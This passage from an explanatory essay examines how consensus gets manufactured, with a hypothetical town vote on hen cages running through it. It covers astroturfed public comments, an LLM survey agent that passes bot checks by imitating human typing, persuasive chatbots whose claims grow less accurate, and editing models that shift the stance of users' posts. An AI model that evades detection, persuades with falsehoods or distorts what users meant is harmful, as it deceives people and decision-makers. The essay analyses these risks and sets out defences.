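The council could reasonably adopt the humane statement and ask a panel of vets, farmers and campaigners to report on cages within a year. Residents would know the town had not yet decided about cages, and the panel could use the time to collect injury records. Banning cages the next day because 95% of residents supported humane treatment would be different, since half of those residents never thought they were voting for a ban.

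Even an honest delay favors farmers who want to keep their cages, because the hens stay in them until the panel reports. Such a farmer may happily endorse humane treatment every year, as long as nobody defines it. A deadline would make this harder, as would a rule about what happens if the panel cannot agree.

Deferring a dispute is riskier when a vote will be difficult to reverse. Dong and colleagues give the example of Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by about one percentage point. The question's wording left real doubt about what a "yes" would have authorised. Canada later passed a law that allows the House of Commons to judge, before a referendum is held, whether its question is clear enough.

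The council could do something similar at almost no cost by adding a few cases to its poll. It would then have to report that 95% of residents want farmers to treat hens humanely but are evenly divided on whether this rules out cages.

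## Fake supporters and the pressure of an apparent majority

Even a carefully worded poll can mislead if some of the responses are fake. Suppose the hypothetical town's council invites letters about banning cages, and 300 residents write in, half for the ban and half against. A consultant who wants the ban then sends 700 supportive letters from people he has invented. The council counts 850 letters in favour out of 1,000 and reports 85% support.

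In astroturfing like this, fake voices enter the count and then real people respond to it. An undecided councillor may vote for the ban because the town seems to want it, and residents who accept cages may stop saying so. If the council discovers the fake letters, it can discard them and correct the count to 50%, but by then the ban may have passed and some residents may have changed what they say.

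Faking a majority is easiest when few real people take part. If *R* real letters show a share *s* in favour, and a campaign wants the council to see a share *t*, then

fake letters needed = *R* × (*t* − *s*) / (1 − *t*)

Raising apparent support from 50% to 85% takes 700 fake letters, but raising it to 60% takes only 75. If 3,000 residents had written instead of 300, reaching 60% would have taken 750.

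### The Southern California air-quality vote

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers fees on gas models and set sales targets for electric ones. The agency expected them to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, the agency received more than 14,000 public comments, most of them opposed to the rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (2025).

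A later Los Angeles Times investigation, *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, found that more than 20,000 opposing comments had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells advocacy campaign software it advertises as AI-powered. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, which opposed the rules.

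Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that, to find out whether the senders were genuine, agency staff contacted 172 people named on the comments, and five replied. Two said they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency said this was too few replies to judge the whole batch. Without assumptions about the people who did not reply, the share of the 172 who never sent a letter could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

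Later accounts made the check sound more conclusive than it was. In a Los Angeles Times opinion article, Mary Nichols, a former chair of the California Air Resources Board, wrote that a majority of respondents had denied sending the comments. She didn't mention that this majority was three people out of five, and she went on to describe a "flood of fake comments". An AI-generated summary on the same page stated that a majority of "named commenters" had not sent the messages, which nobody had shown.

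Other details also look suspicious. Takemura reports that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. But a platform that forwards letters for its users might send them all from one address, and a clumsy template could explain the misplaced thanks.

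CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied that the company had used AI to write the letters, though he said it does so in other campaigns. He suggested that the three people might have forgotten, because the agency asked them nearly a year later. He would not explain how CiviClick had found the senders, citing confidentiality agreements. Klink said the company had made it easy for people to voice their concerns, and that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules.

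The dispute over AI is partly a distraction, because a letter signed with a stranger's name is fake even if someone typed it by hand. If a resident asks a chatbot to draft a letter, then reads and approves it, the letter still expresses her view.

It is also uncertain whether the comments changed the result. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the comments almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though he had a professional interest in saying so. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue over restrictions on gas appliances, and the board member Janet Nguyen said she objected to the cost for households. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have mattered.

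### The net-neutrality comments

In a larger American case, investigators with legal powers established far more about who had sent the comments. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access to them. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

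An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. In internal documents, the group said it wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired companies to collect comments from consumers by offering prizes such as gift cards, but those companies fabricated responses in the names of real people. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but said the organisers had ignored warning signs.

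The other side had slightly more fake comments. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under made-up names in support of the rules, and another 1.6 million fake comments supporting them came from a source investigators couldn't identify. Anyone counting only the fake comments would have seen a country split 52% to 48% in favour of the rules. One student had nearly matched a multimillion-dollar campaign, and the totals on both sides mostly measured how much effort a few people had made.

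Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) argued that people detected this fraud because it was relatively crude, and that AI would let people produce convincing comments in the same quantities. The California case suggests that a large number of comments can still attract attention, since most items on the agency's agenda receive only a handful. A campaign that sent 40 varied letters might have attracted much less attention.

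### Invented, impersonated and mobilised people

The FCC case involved both invented people and real people whose names were used without consent. Impersonation also came to light in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. A third kind of campaign mobilises real people who agree with a position and gives them a prewritten letter to send.

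In 2026, residents of several American cities were arguing about number-plate cameras made by Flock Safety. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) describes how a nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted a mother of four in Knoxville, Tennessee, that July. The nonprofit, which she had never heard of, asked her to speak up for the cameras and offered to use AI to draft an email to officials. She noticed that it would supply text only if she said she supported the cameras, and she wrote her own email against the campaign instead.

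The nonprofit was a partner of Flock, but said it had designed and managed the campaign independently to help residents share their experiences. Craig Aaron, who runs an advocacy group critical of Flock, called it an astroturf project with "no neighbors" and "no communities". The county commission still voted in August to cancel the Flock contract.

Signal Cleveland reported a similar campaign in Ohio. Residents received texts from "Sam with NDC" that linked to a poll bearing the logo of the National Diversity Coalition, a nonprofit whose staff said no Sam worked there. People who clicked "support" were asked how crime had affected them, and then received an AI-written email to send to their council member. Councillor Kris Harsh tried it and typed "Crime hurts us all". The software expanded this into an argument for cameras, ending with "I think that's something we can all agree on." Each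 council member had received about 20 such emails.

Under the symmetry test, letters from invented or impersonated people are manufactured consensus. The consultant in the town would have written his 700 letters whether or not the case against cages was sound. Impersonation also wrongs the people whose names are used, and it is harder to spot because the names and addresses are real.

Mobilised letters are harder to classify because each sender does agree, at least enough to send one. If 400 residents send a letter supplied by a campaign, the council has learned that at least 400 residents are willing to put their names to the ban. If the council then reported that the town supports the ban, it would be manufacturing consensus, because the campaign gave only supporters an easy way to write.

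The number of people the campaign approached would be more informative than the number of letters. Four hundred letters would suggest real enthusiasm if the campaign had invited 1,000 people to write, but very little if it had invited 8,000. Clevinger said CiviClick had approached more than half a million people in California, so even if all 20,000 messages were genuine, only about 4% of those people sent one.

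Some campaigns fall between mobilisation and impersonation. The Contrarian quotes a Knox County resident who said that if people gave answers favourable to the cameras, the website generated a message and sent it to the commission under their names. If that is right, these people had expressed a view but may not have agreed to send it to the commission.

### Language models that answer surveys

Online surveys can also be open to fake respondents. They seem safer than open letters because the pollster chooses whom to ask, but many recruit from panels of people who sign up for small payments. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a language-model agent that could answer such surveys as an assigned persona. It passed nearly all the standard checks for careless or automated respondents. It also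 took a plausible time to read each question and typed its answers one key at a time, with occasional typos.

Westwood calculated that a few dozen fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in major national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. This follows from the formula above. If 490 of 1,000 respondents support a ban on cages, adding 21 fake supporters turns a minority into a majority. So few would be difficult to find among a thousand responses. His work shows that such interference is possible, but not how often it happens.

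*Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) found that when models played people from different backgrounds, their preferences varied plausibly, but the variation collapsed on cognitively demanding tasks. A pollster could therefore try to detect artificial respondents by adding difficult questions and looking for suspiciously similar or fast answers. But a survey about hens would mostly ask for opinions, which the models imitated convincingly.

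A model's views can also enter a survey without fraud, because some genuine participants ask a chatbot to answer for them to save time. Suppose 200 of the council's 1,000 respondents paste the question into the same chatbot and copy its answer, which is against cages. The other 800 split evenly. The council reports 60% support, although nobody tried to influence the result. The 200 copied answers are also no more independent than answers from 200 residents repeating what one vet told them.

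*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem with 250 participants from the online labour platforms Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. It recommends telling participants whether they may use AI, asking them whether they did, tracking keystrokes and including open-ended attention checks. These measures should catch many people who copy and paste, but they offer less protection against an agent like Westwood's, which imitated human typing.

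### Swarms and synthetic consensus

A social media campaign can also create the people a resident thinks she is talking to. In a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. They fear that such swarms will produce "synthetic consensus", an illusion that most people agree, even across political divides.

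The argument is that swarms of fake accounts place the same message in many communities, and readers take the messages as coming from separate people. Some readers then change their views to match what their peers seem to believe and pass the message on, which adds real voices to the fake ones. The fake accounts also reduce the independence that the wisdom of crowds requires, because a thousand accounts with one operator count as one judge under the formula for effective sample size.

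Some of this rests on evidence. Language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes appeared in several countries' election campaigns in 2024. But these are simpler than a swarm, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout from the article's best-documented example of a large influence operation. In that operation, human operators at Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016 to influence American politics. One per cent of users saw 70% of the agency's content.

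The rest of Schroeder and colleagues' argument is a forecast. They think AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators, and that swarms may run millions of small experiments to learn which messages work. They call their predictions of harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money, and they accept that growing public scepticism or a move to smaller communities could reduce the danger. The Russian result is a reason to take these conditions seriously, because a campaign that mainly reaches people who already agree with it may produce many cheap posts but persuade very few people.

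### Why people follow an apparent majority

Psychology experiments give more direct evidence that people respond to a majority, even one made up of actors. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length. People who judged alone almost never got it wrong. But when a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer first, participants agreed with them about a third of the time. About a quarter of participants never did. Conformity fell sharply if one actor gave the correct answer, or if participants wrote their answers privately.

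Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins applied Asch's method to moral dilemmas in *Morality and conformity* (2013). Participants judged the dilemmas either alone or with actors who posed as peers and often gave unusual verdicts. Participants rated normally accepted acts as less permissible when the actors objected to them, and normally condemned acts as more permissible when the actors approved. The same group could push people towards either answer, which is evidence against the idea that social pressure simply improves moral judgment.

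Neither experiment shows that everyone who conformed had changed their mind. Some of Asch's participants later said they had come to doubt their own judgment, so their private opinion had changed, at least briefly. Others said they knew the group was wrong but went along in public because they did not want to stand out. Someone who treats other people's views as evidence may be reasoning well, as the residents in an information cascade do, but will draw a false conclusion if those people are invented.

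The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for public conformity in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). It means expressing a view other than one's own because of perceived social pressure. People who hide their real views this way make the majority look larger, which puts more pressure on the next person.

Suppose 100 residents attend a meeting about the ban, which 40 of them privately support and 60 oppose. Thirty of the opponents will always vote honestly, but the other 30 will raise their hands for the ban if they expect at least 60% of the hall to do so. The ban gets 40 votes if those 30 expect an honest vote, but 70 if the chair opens by announcing that 85% of letters support the ban and this leads them to expect a majority that large in the hall.

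Exposing the fake letters might not reverse this. At the next meeting, the 30 reluctant opponents may remember the 70 hands rather than the letters, and vote the same way again. A search for fake accounts would find nothing wrong, because all 70 hands belong to real residents. But a secret ballot would show 40% support, and publishing that result could bring the next show of hands down to 40 without anyone changing their mind. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

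Public compliance can turn into private belief over time. Kuran argued that when people hide their opinions, they also stop sharing the facts and arguments behind them, which leaves others with less information for forming their own views. In the town where landlords punished outspoken farmers, children who grew up hearing only one side would oppose cages even in a secret ballot, but their agreement would still be largely a result of the farmers' earlier silence.

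The council could separate these effects by asking the same people three times after they hear about the letters. Suppose 5,000 residents were in support beforehand. Afterwards, 5,800 express support when they have to give their names, 5,500 in a secret ballot, and 5,200 in a second secret ballot held after the council reveals that the letters were fake. If nobody moved in the opposite direction at any step, 300 people were only complying in public, 300 had relied on the apparent majority, and 200 still hold their new view. The council would have to ask further questions to learn whether those 200 have found good reasons for it.

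### Defences and their costs

The most obvious defence is to check identities. Schroeder and colleagues recommend stronger proof that accounts belong to real people, but point out that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules may also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who rely on anonymity.

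In the town, a farm worker who lives in his employer's cottage may oppose cages but be afraid to sign a letter. If the council publishes every name, it removes the invented supporters but loses him too, and increases the pressure that causes preference falsification. The council needs to know that each letter comes from a different resident, but it does not have to publish who wrote what. It could mail a single-use code to each adult and separate the codes from the replies, as a secret ballot does. Residents without a fixed address would still need another way to take part.

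Checking a random sample of senders takes less work and requires nothing of most people. If 60 randomly chosen senders all confirm their letters, the council can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the letters are fake. Getting replies is difficult, as the California agency discovered, and real people are often too busy to respond, so a missing reply doesn't prove that a sender was invented. The council could also contact people who wrote unprompted letters for comparison. If half of them replied but only 3% of the suspicious batch did, the difference would itself be evidence of fake letters. The council should contact both groups within days, before genuine senders forget their letters.

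Software can also search for signs of coordination, such as accounts that post similar messages at the same time. Schroeder and colleagues prefer this to judging whether posts are true, because it lets a platform act against fake accounts without deciding who is right. But genuine campaigns are coordinated too, and swarms can vary their wording to avoid detection. If 20 out of 1,000 letters are fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine letters will flag 19 fake letters and 49 from real residents.

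These mistakes may mainly affect people who find writing hardest. Someone who copies a charity's template, or uses AI because she is not fluent in English, is more likely to sound like a machine than a retired lawyer. The council should therefore contact the sender of a flagged letter rather than delete the letter.

A false accusation of astroturfing can also silence people. 404 Media reports that defenders of Flock have portrayed the company's opponents as well-funded radicals spreading propaganda for China, when the opponents are ordinary citizens with varied politics. Officials who believe such an accusation can ignore real opposition, just as officials fooled by fake supporters can ignore a real majority. Anyone who calls a campaign fake should therefore have to say which people are invented, impersonated or paid, and give evidence.

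The New York Attorney General recommended safeguards against automated bulk submissions and recommended that campaigners get people's consent before commenting in their names. The council could also make large numbers less useful by considering each argument once, regardless of how many letters repeat it, because a good argument about hens' injuries is just as good if a consultant wrote it. This works less well for personal testimony, like the experiences of crime that the Cleveland website asked for, because an official cannot assess a story without knowing whether it is true.

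If the council wants to know how many residents support a ban, it should survey a random sample drawn from the register of residents. A consultant can send as many letters as he likes, but he can't add invented people to that sample. The council would still have to persuade the sampled residents to answer, and to answer for themselves instead of asking a chatbot.

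## Persuasion and rewriting by language models

Instead of inventing residents, a campaign can try to change the minds of real ones. Suppose a charity sends every undecided adult in the hypothetical town a chatbot instructed to argue against cages. The 1,000 people who leaned towards accepting cages change sides, and support for "Hens should not be kept in cages" rises from 50% to 60%. If an egg producer had sent the same chatbot with the opposite instructions, the 1,000 who leaned against cages would have changed sides, and support would have fallen to 40%. Although the residents answer sincerely in both cases, the level of support depends on who wrote the instructions and not on whether cages are wrong, so both results fail the symmetry test.

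For this to happen in the real world, chatbots would have to change people's opinions whichever side they argued for.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

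The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised agreement by about 12 points relative to the comparison group. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a study of 4,829 participants, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that written messages still have some effect. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

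These are points on a rating scale, not percentages of people. A 12-point shift would move a resident who rates the case against cages at 45 past the midpoint but leave someone at 10 firmly opposed. The effect on an endorsement rate therefore depends on how many people start near the midpoint.

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, 27% better than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

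About 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive setups. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

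### Comparisons with human persuaders

A 12-point shift might be unremarkable if a good human advocate could do the same. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

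| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

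The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. An advocate for the wrong side may therefore lose little persuasive power by having to rely on false claims.

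When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the amount they gave by 21 pence, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

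A poll's date can matter as much as its wording. Of the people who initially opposed the position and talked to the AI, 48% ended up supporting it. If 480 of the town's 1,000 opposing leaners did the same, support would rise to about 55%. If the conversions then faded as much as the AI's average effect did, about 14% of them would remain ten months later, and support would fall back to about 51%. A charity that knew this would ask the council to hold its poll in the week of the campaign.

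The participants were also paid volunteers, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Residents contacted by an unsolicited chatbot about hens might close the chat after one message.

### Voters moved in both directions

The policy experiments show that models are persuasive, but a stricter test of the town example needs models that argue opposite sides of the same choice. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran such a test before the 2024 US presidential election in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and measured their preference on a 100-point scale.

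A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots also moved people towards their less preferred candidate in Canada and Poland. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

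The larger of the two American effects favoured Harris, which would be some evidence that the case for her was better if both chatbots were equally skilled and honest. But one group of participants may have held their opinions less firmly, or the model may have known more material that favoured one candidate. The models that supported right-wing candidates also made more inaccurate claims. It is clearer that a campaign could have moved people towards either candidate by choosing the instructions, since both chatbots worked.

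These effects are much smaller than those on policy, perhaps because most Americans already had firm opinions about both candidates. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might be more or less persuasive.

### Moral questions

Opinions about policy often depend on facts that a model can supply, such as what a tax would cost. A moral dilemma usually states all the relevant facts, so an argument about it has to rely on something else. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that defended rules against doing harm and another that defended whatever produced the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, then discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later.

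In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act prevents something worse. In the other half, a similar act does less good than harm, so both moral approaches reject it. The standard method for scoring the answers uses both kinds:

outcome score = share of unhelpful harms rejected − share of helpful harms rejected

rule score = share of helpful harms rejected / (1 − outcome score)

Someone who rejects 90% of the unhelpful harms and 40% of the helpful ones has an outcome score of 0.5 and a rule score of 0.8. A person who is indifferent to harm would also accept the unhelpful harms, so the method does not count that person as a committed utilitarian.

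Each chatbot raised the score that matched its approach. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later, when everyone judged the dilemmas alone again, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting differences as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants had already discussed these dilemmas, so some may have remembered their conclusions.

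A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the change extended to 11 policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, including legal euthanasia and firearm restrictions. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot put more weight on moral rules, and this was associated with a lower intention to vote for all 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot also changed moral inclinations, but this had no significant indirect effect on voting intentions for any policy. This may be because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences would be. These estimates of indirect effects assume that nothing else explains why people with higher rule scores were less willing to vote for the policies.

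A smaller study supports the same conclusion. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts a person had rated above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness on acts rated below it. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ratings fell from 7.5 to about 7.0. Both changes were still present two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed other topics with them.

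This design has a weakness, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, even if nobody has argued with them. The average rating in the control conversations stayed flat, but it combined high and low ratings, whose drifts could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Random assignment to a strict or lenient chatbot would have settled the matter more directly.

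### Do people respond to the reasons?

An experiment in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that AI advice could push people towards either a selfish or a generous choice. This would be less troubling if people moved only when they heard a good argument. A later experiment in the paper tested whether that was the case, using everyday dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then discover that you could get $300 for it online.

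In the main test, 663 British participants received advice to choose the selfish option. Some read good reasons for the advice, some read only a restatement of the dilemma after the recommendation, and others read absurd reasons, such as the prediction of "mythical fortune-telling squirrels". Advice without reasons moved people about seven points towards selfishness, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about seven points away from selfishness.

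Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept moral advice if it seems good enough. In the town, people would then reject a chatbot's claim that hens enjoy broken bones, but they would accept a fluent argument for the wrong side. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reached a similar result on a single life-and-death dilemma. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) instead found that advice with reasoning changed moral judgments more than unexplained advice, and had about as much influence as pressure from other people. The disagreement matters because people who defer to an adviser adopt whatever it recommends, whereas a better case has at least some advantage with people who pay attention to reasons.

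So the two-way pattern carries over from politics to morality, but the size of the effects is much less clear. The moral experiments are smaller and use different scales, and none compared an AI with expert human persuaders as the policy experiments did. The effect of citing many facts may also not carry over. In a debate about hen cages, a chatbot could cite dozens of figures about injuries and egg prices, but it would have no more facts to cite on how to weigh injuries against prices.

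### Persuasion by accurate evidence

A defender of these systems could reply that good persuasion is supposed to change minds. If a chatbot correctly tells a resident how often caged hens break bones, she has as good a reason to reconsider her view as if a vet had told her. A rule that excluded her new opinion because a machine supplied the evidence would also exclude many opinions people form by reading books.

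In the best-known example, a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a language model discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. According to a summary by Landes and colleagues, endorsement of the theories fell by 20% on average, and this effect had not changed significantly after two months. It was much more durable than the shifts in policy attitudes. The conversations also plausibly pass the symmetry test, since a model that has to answer a believer's specific claims with accurate evidence should do much better when the theory is false.

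The accuracy requirement is essential because conversation can persuade people of falsehoods as well as truths. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Any advantage for the truth therefore has to come from restricting what the model may say.

A rough calculation shows how such a restriction could help. In the 2025 experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Suppose a model limited to accurate facts could find 12 useful ones if the case against cages were sound, but only four if it were not. If the claims caused the persuasion, the model would move opinion by 3.6 points in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so a large shift would be evidence for the case. Without the restriction, the model could add eight invented facts to the four accurate ones and move opinion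 by 3.6 points even if the case were unsound.

A chatbot that argues for one side can mislead people even if everything it says is true. If there were 12 true and relevant facts in favour of cages and 12 against, a one-sided chatbot would mention only the 12 that support its side. Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". This is much less of a problem in the conspiracy experiments because the evidence is so lopsided. The council could reduce the problem by giving residents a chatbot instructed to present the best evidence on both sides, and by asking the farmer and the campaigner to check its list of evidence.

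Listeners can also protect themselves by discounting a source they think is biased, but this can lead them to discount well-supported arguments too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told a model to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence. The model was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

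### Edits that change the message

A resident can recognise that a chatbot is arguing with her, but she may not notice a model's influence when she asks it to improve her own post about cages. Research has found that writing with an opinionated language model can bias the opinions people express. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2023. Teng and colleagues cite a later study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after researchers had warned them about the bias.

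Language models can bias the texts they help write without anyone designing them to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked them to draft or improve social media posts, with explicit instructions to preserve the author's voice and meaning. The researchers then scored the stance of the original and the new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using software trained on texts whose stance people had labelled.

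All the models studied shifted opinions on at least some topics, mostly in the same direction as one another. For example, edits tended to make posts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. One model, Google's Gemma 3, shifted opinions significantly on every topic. The main analysis excluded edits that reversed an author's stance, on the grounds that authors would probably notice and reject them.

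A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict how its edits will change a post. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed positive views but made other people's posts more negative. The scores came from software, which might mistake a change of style for a change of opinion. However, the scores moved in the expected direction when the researchers gave the models an ideological viewpoint to adopt.

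Platforms can also influence how people read one another's posts. X has a feature that uses the model Grok to explain posts, and Tsirtsis and colleagues tested its published instructions on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's explanatory claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, most of the claims agreed with the post and only 4% opposed it. The researchers traced the imbalance to a single instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, there was no statistically significant bias.

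### How small edits add up

An edit that changes one post slightly might seem harmless. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to show how the changes can accumulate when people read one another's edited posts. Suppose opinions about cages run from 0 (acceptable) to 1 (wrong). If a resident's opinion is *x*, her edited post expresses

edited opinion = *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × *v*

The AI's neutral point, *v*, is the opinion that editing leaves unchanged, and *m* measures how much of the author's own opinion survives editing. With *m* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.8, one edit shifts the opinion expressed in a resident's post from 0.5 to 0.53.

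Everyone then reads everyone else's posts and forms a new opinion. They give a weight *s*, their stubbornness, to the opinion they started with, and the remaining weight to what they read. If all the residents start at 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, their opinion after one round is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They write their next posts from that position, and the AI moves those posts a little further. After the second round, they are at about 0.541, and after the third at about 0.554. The steps get smaller until opinions settle at the point where another round changes nothing:

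*x*\* = (*s* × *x*₀ + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) × *v*) / (1 − (1 − *s*) × *m*)

where *x*₀ is the starting opinion. With these numbers, *x*\* is 0.164 / 0.28, or about 0.586. The final shift is about 0.09, nearly three times the effect of a single edit.

A yes-or-no poll can make this modest shift look much larger. If every resident started at 0.45 and said yes only when their opinion was above 0.5, the poll would show no support. One edit would bring their posts to 0.485, still below the threshold, but their opinions would eventually settle at 0.55, and the poll would then show 100% support. The tool would have the same effect whether or not the case against cages was sound.

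Stubbornness largely determines whether edits accumulate. If *s* were 0.6 in the first example, the final shift would be only about 0.02, less than the effect of one edit. As *s* approaches zero, everyone's opinion approaches the AI's neutral point of 0.8, wherever it started.

The formula assumes that people are identical, that they all use the same tool for every post, and that they keep reading and averaging opinions indefinitely. It also assumes that readers take an edited post as the author's real opinion, that no new evidence arrives, and that nobody stops using the tool because it misrepresented them. Experiments and real-world data support the basic model of people averaging opinions, but Tsirtsis and colleagues added the AI editing, and no study has yet measured its effect on the opinions of a whole community.

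The researchers relaxed some of their assumptions in computer simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users. The simulated users differed in their opinions and stubbornness, only some of them used the tool, and the edits followed the pattern the researchers had measured in Gemma 3. With 60% of users relying on the tool, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit, the largest ratio among the combinations tested. The ratio was smaller when users were more stubborn.

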